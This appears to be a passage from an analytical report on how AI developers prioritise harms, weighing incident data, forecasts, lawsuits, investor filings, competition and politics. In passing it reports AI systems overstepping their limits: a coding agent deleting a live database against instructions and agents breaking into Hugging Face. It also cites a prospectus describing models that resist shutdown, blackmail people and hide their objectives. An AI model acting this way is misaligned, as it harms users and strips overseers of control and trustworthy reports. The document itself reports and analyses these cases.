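The number rose by about 70% in 2025 and passed that year's total within the first eight months of 2026. But the monitor counts what journalists write about, using software to sort and group the articles, so a year of intense public interest in AI would raise the total even if nothing else changed. The World Internet Conference also warns in a note against reading the growth as a rise in actual incidents.

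The totals also depend on what each collector counts. According to MIT Sloan, MIT's incident tracker covers just over 1,400 incidents in total, less than a third of the number the OECD monitor recorded in 2025.

The World Internet Conference, based in Beijing, judges that the most pressing risks today are crime and misuse, false or faked information, and failures in critical systems. Its examples include attackers who used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials, and a faked video of a candidate withdrawing from Ireland's 2025 presidential election. In another case, an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes.

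The evidence for slower social harms is suggestive but less certain. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. It could not separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as changes in how firms hire. The World Internet Conference relies mainly on capability tests and expert opinion for catastrophes, because there is little real-world experience of them.

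Fraud is prominent in the incident records but not in the other lists. The experts do not place it among their top five harms by severity, and most safety frameworks give it no category of its own, although Meta's includes large-scale scams among its cyber outcomes. The *AI Model Risk Catalog*, a study of about 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face, found that developers and researchers both neglect fraud and manipulation. Most of those developers are not frontier laboratories, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google, but it suggests that the neglect is not limited to frontier laboratories.

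The World Internet Conference does not put all the risks in one order. It sorts situations by how urgent they are and how far-reaching and reversible the harm would be:

- Urgent but local harms call for a rapid response, such as warnings to possible victims and cooperation between platforms.
- Widespread harms that build up slowly call for long-term monitoring, followed by changes to training, teaching or support for workers.
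- Urgent harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse call for tests of dangerous capabilities before release, and perhaps a delay.
- Local harms that are less urgent and easy to correct call for routine management.

This supports the developers' basic division between harms that can hold back a release and those they handle in other ways. A wave of scams calls for a quick response from banks and platforms more than for a capability threshold. But this isn't a reason to neglect the second group, and the scheme is qualitative, with no numbers behind its judgements.

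The report is also not completely independent of AI developers or of the Delphi study. Its contributors include people from the AI developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax. At least three people who worked on it are also listed as Delphi study authors, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the report. Agreement between the two is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

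### Why past incidents cannot rank rare catastrophes

Incident counts give every incident the same weight, however much damage it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4,600 incidents a year cause an average of $1 million in damage each, or $4.6 billion in total. A single $100 billion disaster would do as much damage as almost 22 years of these incidents but add only one to the count.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that one is unlikely. No AI incident has killed a million people in the roughly four years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But even if the chance of such a disaster had been 50% every year, there would still have been about a 6% chance of four years without one (0.5^4 = 0.0625). Four years is therefore too short a period to rule out even a very high risk with much confidence, or to distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one of 0.01%.

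Past incidents are a poor guide to future harm because the models keep changing. Incidents from the years when GPT-4 was the best model reveal little about what attackers could do with a later model as skilled at hacking as Astra. And if safeguards have prevented a biological attack, the incident records look the same as they would if no one had ever tried one.

Forecasts have the opposite weakness. They cover rare events but are hard to check. Suppose one group puts the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21% by 2030 and another puts it at 2%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first group had given that outcome a 79% chance and the second 98%. Someone who began by trusting both groups equally should then trust the second only slightly more, at about 55% to 45%. A catastrophe would favor the first group much more strongly, but that evidence would come too late to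 be useful.

The survey's forecasts are even harder to score because each depends on a scenario. If governments and companies adopt new protections, the business-as-usual forecasts no longer apply, and the survey describes pragmatic mitigations too vaguely for anyone to tell whether they have been adopted. Some outcomes, such as a global breakdown of trust, also have no agreed measure. Forecasts at the lower levels of the scale are easier to test. Researchers could check by 2030 whether a given risk had caused 100 deaths or $100 million in losses, if they could agree on how much of the harm was due to AI.

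## Do commercial and reputational interests shape the ranking?

Forecasts and incident records can't establish which harms are worst, so developers have considerable freedom in ranking them. Critics suspect that companies use this freedom to serve their own interests, but they make two opposing accusations.

### Two opposed charges

The first charge is that developers work harder on harms that would embarrass them than on harms that could kill people. A chatbot that praises Hitler makes headlines within hours, while a weak defence against a future catastrophe may go unnoticed for years. One person interviewed by Reuel and colleagues made the first part of this charge, saying that worries about reputation lead companies to concentrate on toxic output. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, made the second part when he resigned in May 2024.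 He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month.

Anthropic faces a similar complaint about its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. The filing became public on 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi objects that the company mentions the risk to human survival only briefly. He thinks it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business.

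The best reply to this charge is that blocking offensive text takes little away from work on weapons. Software grades most content tests, so dropping them would free very few biologists to work on weapons risk. Work on offensive text may also help with graver dangers. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in December 2022 that OpenAI had tried hard to stop ChatGPT from saying offensive things and had failed, which was worrying because nobody had a better method for controlling more powerful systems. However, work on offensive text helps in this way only when a developer changes the model itself. A filter that hides hateful replies protects the brand just as well, but the developer learns nothing from it about controlling the model.

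AI ethics researchers make the opposite charge. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. They argued that talk of an AI apocalypse exaggerates what the systems can do and draws attention away from harms that companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands.

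On this view, a warning of catastrophe is a form of advertising, since only a very capable product could end the world. The State of AI, a commentary site, wrote shortly before Anthropic's filing that talk of existential risk had had little downside for the company and had distinguished it from competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as, in some ways, the company's main selling point.

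But a claim can be good advertising and still be true. Many people who warn of catastrophe have no model to sell, including most of the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed. The warnings can also be bad for business. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10%, weeks before the company offered its shares to the public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) described the end of civilisation as a major risk factor.

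There is also some evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. This answers the charge of distraction as it applies to the public, but it doesn't show how a company divides its budget, where time spent on one harm can't be spent on another.

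### Four ways to tell

Motives are hard to observe, but self-interest and concern for severity should leave different traces.

| Test | If self-interest sets the order | If severity sets the order |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Categories appear after scandals and lawsuits | Categories appear before the harm, or when new evidence arrives |
| Cost | Top ranks go to harms that are cheap to guard against | Developers accept delays and lost sales to prevent the worst harms |
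| Omission | Harms from the developer's own business are missing | Such harms are listed, or the developer explains why not |
| Competition | Promises weaken when rivals might get ahead | Promises weaken only if keeping them would protect nobody |

None of these tests is decisive. A lawsuit, for example, threatens a company and also tells it something about its product.

### Timing: after the lawsuit

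Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to the suicide of their 16-year-old son. On 27 October, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for every new model. It already had tests for suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI had begun this work before the lawsuit, although the order of events looks bad for the company. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it mentioned that it was studying how models affect emotional well-being. In the GPT-5 system card, published about three weeks before the Raines sued, it said it was still developing ways to measure emotional dependency. The lawsuit probably led OpenAI to turn this research into a routine test sooner than it otherwise would have.

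OpenAI also had a good reason to act that was unrelated to its reputation. In October it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Harm on this scale is worth testing for whether or not anyone sues. But ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users before the lawsuit, and OpenAI could have made this estimate earlier.

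xAI's scandals had less effect on its tests. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X. The company deleted posts, said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, and apologised. It blamed a change to the instructions around the model, which had led Grok to echo extreme views from other users' posts. The framework xAI published the next month still covered only malicious use and loss of control, and its 2026 card for Grok 4.20 has no separate score for hate speech. If reputation governed the choice of tests, xAI had every reason to add one. It seems to have repaired the product without changing the list.

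In January 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photographs. X first allowed only paying subscribers to generate images in replies. Less than a week later, after regulators had begun investigations and two countries had blocked Grok, X announced measures to stop anyone from using Grok on X to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The first restriction could have had an innocent purpose, since payment records make users easier to trace, but it left the harmful function available to subscribers. The later measures show that a stronger fix had been available and that outside pressure helped bring it about.

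The threshold categories have a different history. OpenAI was tracking both cyber risk and biological weapons by December 2023. Its agents broke into Hugging Face more than two and a half years later, and no one is known to have caused a biological disaster with its models. OpenAI tracked these risks early on purpose, noting in its framework that experience with released models is a good source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may require safeguards before they happen.

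Even so, OpenAI's strictest precautions and much of its effort came after the embarrassment of the break-in, although the category already existed. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was slowing its work because of the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating. In October it reorganised the Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave, around five values, beginning with faithfulness to what people intend. NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models* connects this change to the scrutiny that followed the break-in.

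### What does a high rank cost?

The limits on Astra are the best evidence against the charge of self-interest. OpenAI withheld the model's most advanced cyber abilities from most customers, although security companies would have paid for them, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra entirely. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes containment as a growing cost of frontier development. OpenAI acknowledged in November that its new requirements slow releases.

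OpenAI has also delayed its public sale of shares. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, the company filed a confidential draft prospectus in May 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not go public that year because it was concentrating on safety. Outsiders cannot check that reason, and the company may have had others.

A cynic could answer that the caution paid for itself. Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell in full also advertises how good it is. Investors don't seem to have fled. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026 and reportedly raised about $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But it had earlier hoped to raise at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion, and nobody knows what its valuation would have been without the delays.

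Even a company that cared only about its share price would have a reason to try to prevent catastrophes and rank them highly. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any developer's model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

Self-interest would not make a company careful enough, because the company would bear only part of the damage from a disaster. In a hypothetical case, delaying a model would cost its developer $2 billion, while releasing it now might cause a disaster that does $500 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $50 billion.

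| Who decides | Loss if the disaster happens | Chance of disaster at which the delay is worth $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that counts only its own losses | $50 billion | 4% |
| Someone who counts everyone's losses | $500 billion | 0.4% |

At any probability between 0.4% and 4%, the selfish developer releases the model even though the public would have preferred it to wait. Insurance might narrow this gap by putting a price on the risk, but Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Commercial interest can therefore lead a company to rank the worst harms first and still do too little about them.

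OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement may reflect commercial interests. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. OpenAI treats the same ability as a severe risk, yet its framework requires less of a model that reaches High in this category than in the other two. The weakest requirements therefore apply to the ability developers most want. OpenAI can reply that a research assistant used inside the company gives outsiders little to misuse, and that its promise to halt development at the Critical level still applies. That distinction is reasonable, but stopping would also be most expensive once a model reaches Critical.

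Anthropic, whatever its motives, took one of the costliest stands of any developer over harms that were not among the threshold categories in its safety framework. It refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

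### What companies tell investors

A company's prospectus or annual report lists what the company thinks could cost it money. If its safety framework were only a disguised list of threats to the business, the two documents should list much the same risks.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 US public companies filed with the SEC. The share that named AI as a risk grew from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers also classified 444 sentences from 50 companies by hand. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, though companies were paying more attention to harms such as cyberattacks and fraud. Many of the statements were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing.

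This order partly reflects the law, which requires companies to report risks to themselves. Most of the companies also use AI without developing it, and 26% of them named AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business. The study still offers evidence of how companies describe risks to investors. It also cites earlier research in which companies understated climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators pressed them.

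In Anthropic's prospectus, 93 of the 335 pages are about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, the rocket and AI company. Alongside the usual warnings about competitors and chip supplies, Anthropic describes models that resist being shut down, blackmail people or act without permission. It says that its models already write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt the work meant to control it. It also says that models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make alignment harder to measure.

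Lawyers have a strong incentive to list every risk, because shareholders would find it harder to sue over a danger that Anthropic had named in advance. The length of the risk section is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. But naming extinction isn't standard practice, and it could also hurt the company. Anthropic warns investors that its own public statements about AI risks may be used against it in court. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also says mishandling safety could damage its brand and its results.

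OpenAI's risk section remains confidential, but the company has shown investors a similar document, which CNBC obtained. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* reports that OpenAI listed its dependence on Microsoft, a possible conflict over Taiwan that could cut off its chip supply, and lawsuits over suicides that ChatGPT allegedly triggered. OpenAI called the list standard legal disclosure, but it shows that self-harm had become a financial risk as well as a safety category, as one would expect if the Raine lawsuit had affected the company's priorities.

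### Harms from the developer's own business

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, criticises the same prospectus for a different omission. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) thinks Anthropic says too little about everyone who is not a shareholder, rather than about the end of the world, as thezvi does. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. The table below sets some of the harms in the prospectus beside the frameworks of the six large developers compared earlier.

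| Harm | In Anthropic's prospectus | Threshold category at the six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Misuse that could do even more damage than past cyberattacks | All six |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks with its models, and thefts from the company | Five; Anthropic only tested for it in 2025 |
| Models acting on their own | Harmful action at scale without human intervention | All six, in varying forms |
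| Concentration of power and wealth | Could erode trust and destabilise world politics | None |
| Energy, land and water | Local opposition and new charges could hurt the business | None |
| Economic disruption | Greater than with earlier technologies | None |
| Overreliance on AI | Mentioned once, according to Chakravorti | None |
| Loss of workers' skills | Not mentioned, according to Chakravorti | None |

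Anthropic knows about several harms for which neither it nor its competitors set thresholds. Its prospectus discusses data centres mainly as a problem for Anthropic, because neighbours may object and regulators may impose costs. Someone whose water bill rises appears only as a possible opponent. Anthropic goes a little further on jobs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes its commitment to study economic disruption and mentions $200 million for work with governments on the subject.

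Some of Chakravorti's examples are unfair to Anthropic. He mentions a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined after relying on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who labelled traumatic material. The Dutch scandal predates Anthropic, and the Kenyan worker's labelling was for OpenAI. Chakravorti recognises that a prospectus is the wrong place to look for harms to the public, so he proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". This is a natural request to make of Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects.

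As noted earlier, capability tests cannot detect such harms, which is an innocent explanation for why safety frameworks set no thresholds for them. That limitation doesn't explain why many developers have stopped publishing their energy figures, or why so few release reports cover working conditions. Developers could report both without inventing a new test. I think the critics have the stronger argument about what developers omit.

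### Competition

OpenAI's framework allows it to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protections. Goldman and Kahn quoted a short version of this clause in April 2025. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, concluded that competitive pressure governs its decisions and that none of its promises is "carved in stone".

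The full clause is narrower than they made it sound. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done. It may then adjust its safeguards in that area only if three conditions are met:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to prove this.

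The idea behind this is sensible. If anyone can get help with a weapon from one company's model, strict rules at another company stop few attackers and mostly inconvenience honest users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a competitor's equally capable model stops 40%. Attackers who try every model will succeed with the weaker one whatever OpenAI does. Those who try only ChatGPT will succeed more often if OpenAI relaxes its rules, so whether the first condition is met depends on how many attackers try other models. OpenAI would have to estimate that number itself, despite having a stake in the result.

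The third condition sets a low standard. In the example, OpenAI could drop from 95% to 41% and still be more protective than its competitor, so the least careful developer would determine how careful the others have to be. OpenAI has behaved better than this worst case, since it responded to Astra by tightening its controls.

Competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions about safeguards even without the clause. Under a less noticed passage of the framework, when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that other companies have already released. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly.

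In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. thezvi finds the same position in the prospectus. Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own, but it wants any slowdown in frontier development to apply across the industry.

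The argument for this change is that a careful company which stops alone hands the lead to a less careful one. That could well be true, but every developer can use the argument, and if all of them do, none will stop. The change also meant that the pledge lapsed around the time it might have become expensive, as one would expect if the company were acting out of self-interest. OpenAI offers a small counterexample to the argument. It paused some of its training alone for two weeks in August 2026, and by thezvi's account Anthropic was the company that struggled that quarter, relative to OpenAI and others. Two weeks is short, though, and a year-long pause might end differently.

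Competition may also affect how long testing takes. The Decoder noted that the 2025 framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of preparedness, replied that automation had allowed "a good balance". Automation could shorten a review without making it worse, but it can't speed up the work of an expert who needs weeks to find an unfamiliar danger. Around the same time, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology called such definitions an excuse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see the framework updated, but he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of some fine-tuned models (those given extra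 training for a particular purpose).

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had closed its team for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July, weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and wrote that the company described the change as streamlining before a sale of shares. If the report were accurate, it would be a case of commercial interest overriding the severity of the risks.

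An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. Constantin added the denial to her article the next day and admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

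Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for biology and cyber, but they disagree about whether this amounts to disbanding the team. A cyber specialist who works beside the people building a model will learn sooner what it can do. The drawback, Constantin points out, is that no single team sees all the risks together. That would matter for a danger that crosses categories, such as the break-in, in which a misalignment problem became a cyberattack.

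OpenAI's later conduct fits the denial somewhat better. Within weeks of the reorganisation it restricted Astra and paused training, which a company that had given up on catastrophic risk would be unlikely to do. But the break-in and the attention it received could have forced any team to take those steps, however it was organised. I give the dispute little weight in either direction.

### Political pressure

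Governments also influence which harms it is convenient for developers to rank highly. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change. That may be largely true, because the institute had already been testing models for chemical, biological and cyber risks. Even so, developers could tell from the announcement that the government did not want to hear about bias or freedom of speech.

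In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that NIST, the US standards agency, remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use. The plan also called for testing frontier models for cyber, biological and other national security risks. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of ideological neutrality, which gave developers with government customers a financial reason to be careful about how they discussed bias. The European code of practice, finalized that month, moved in the other direction by requiring signatories to assess harmful manipulation.

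Politics cannot have created the basic order, because weapons and cyberattacks were already on OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists in 2023, when both countries had different governments. Politics also cannot explain most of the decline in reporting on bias, since nearly all of the decline in the figures from Reuel and colleagues came before President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The political climate may have made it easier for companies to keep neglecting bias, as one interviewee suggested, but they had begun to neglect it earlier.

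Concern about catastrophe has not won political favour either. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico, says Anthropic warns investors that its positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and staff visa decisions. A company that wanted only to please the current US government would talk less about bias, and probably less about extinction too.
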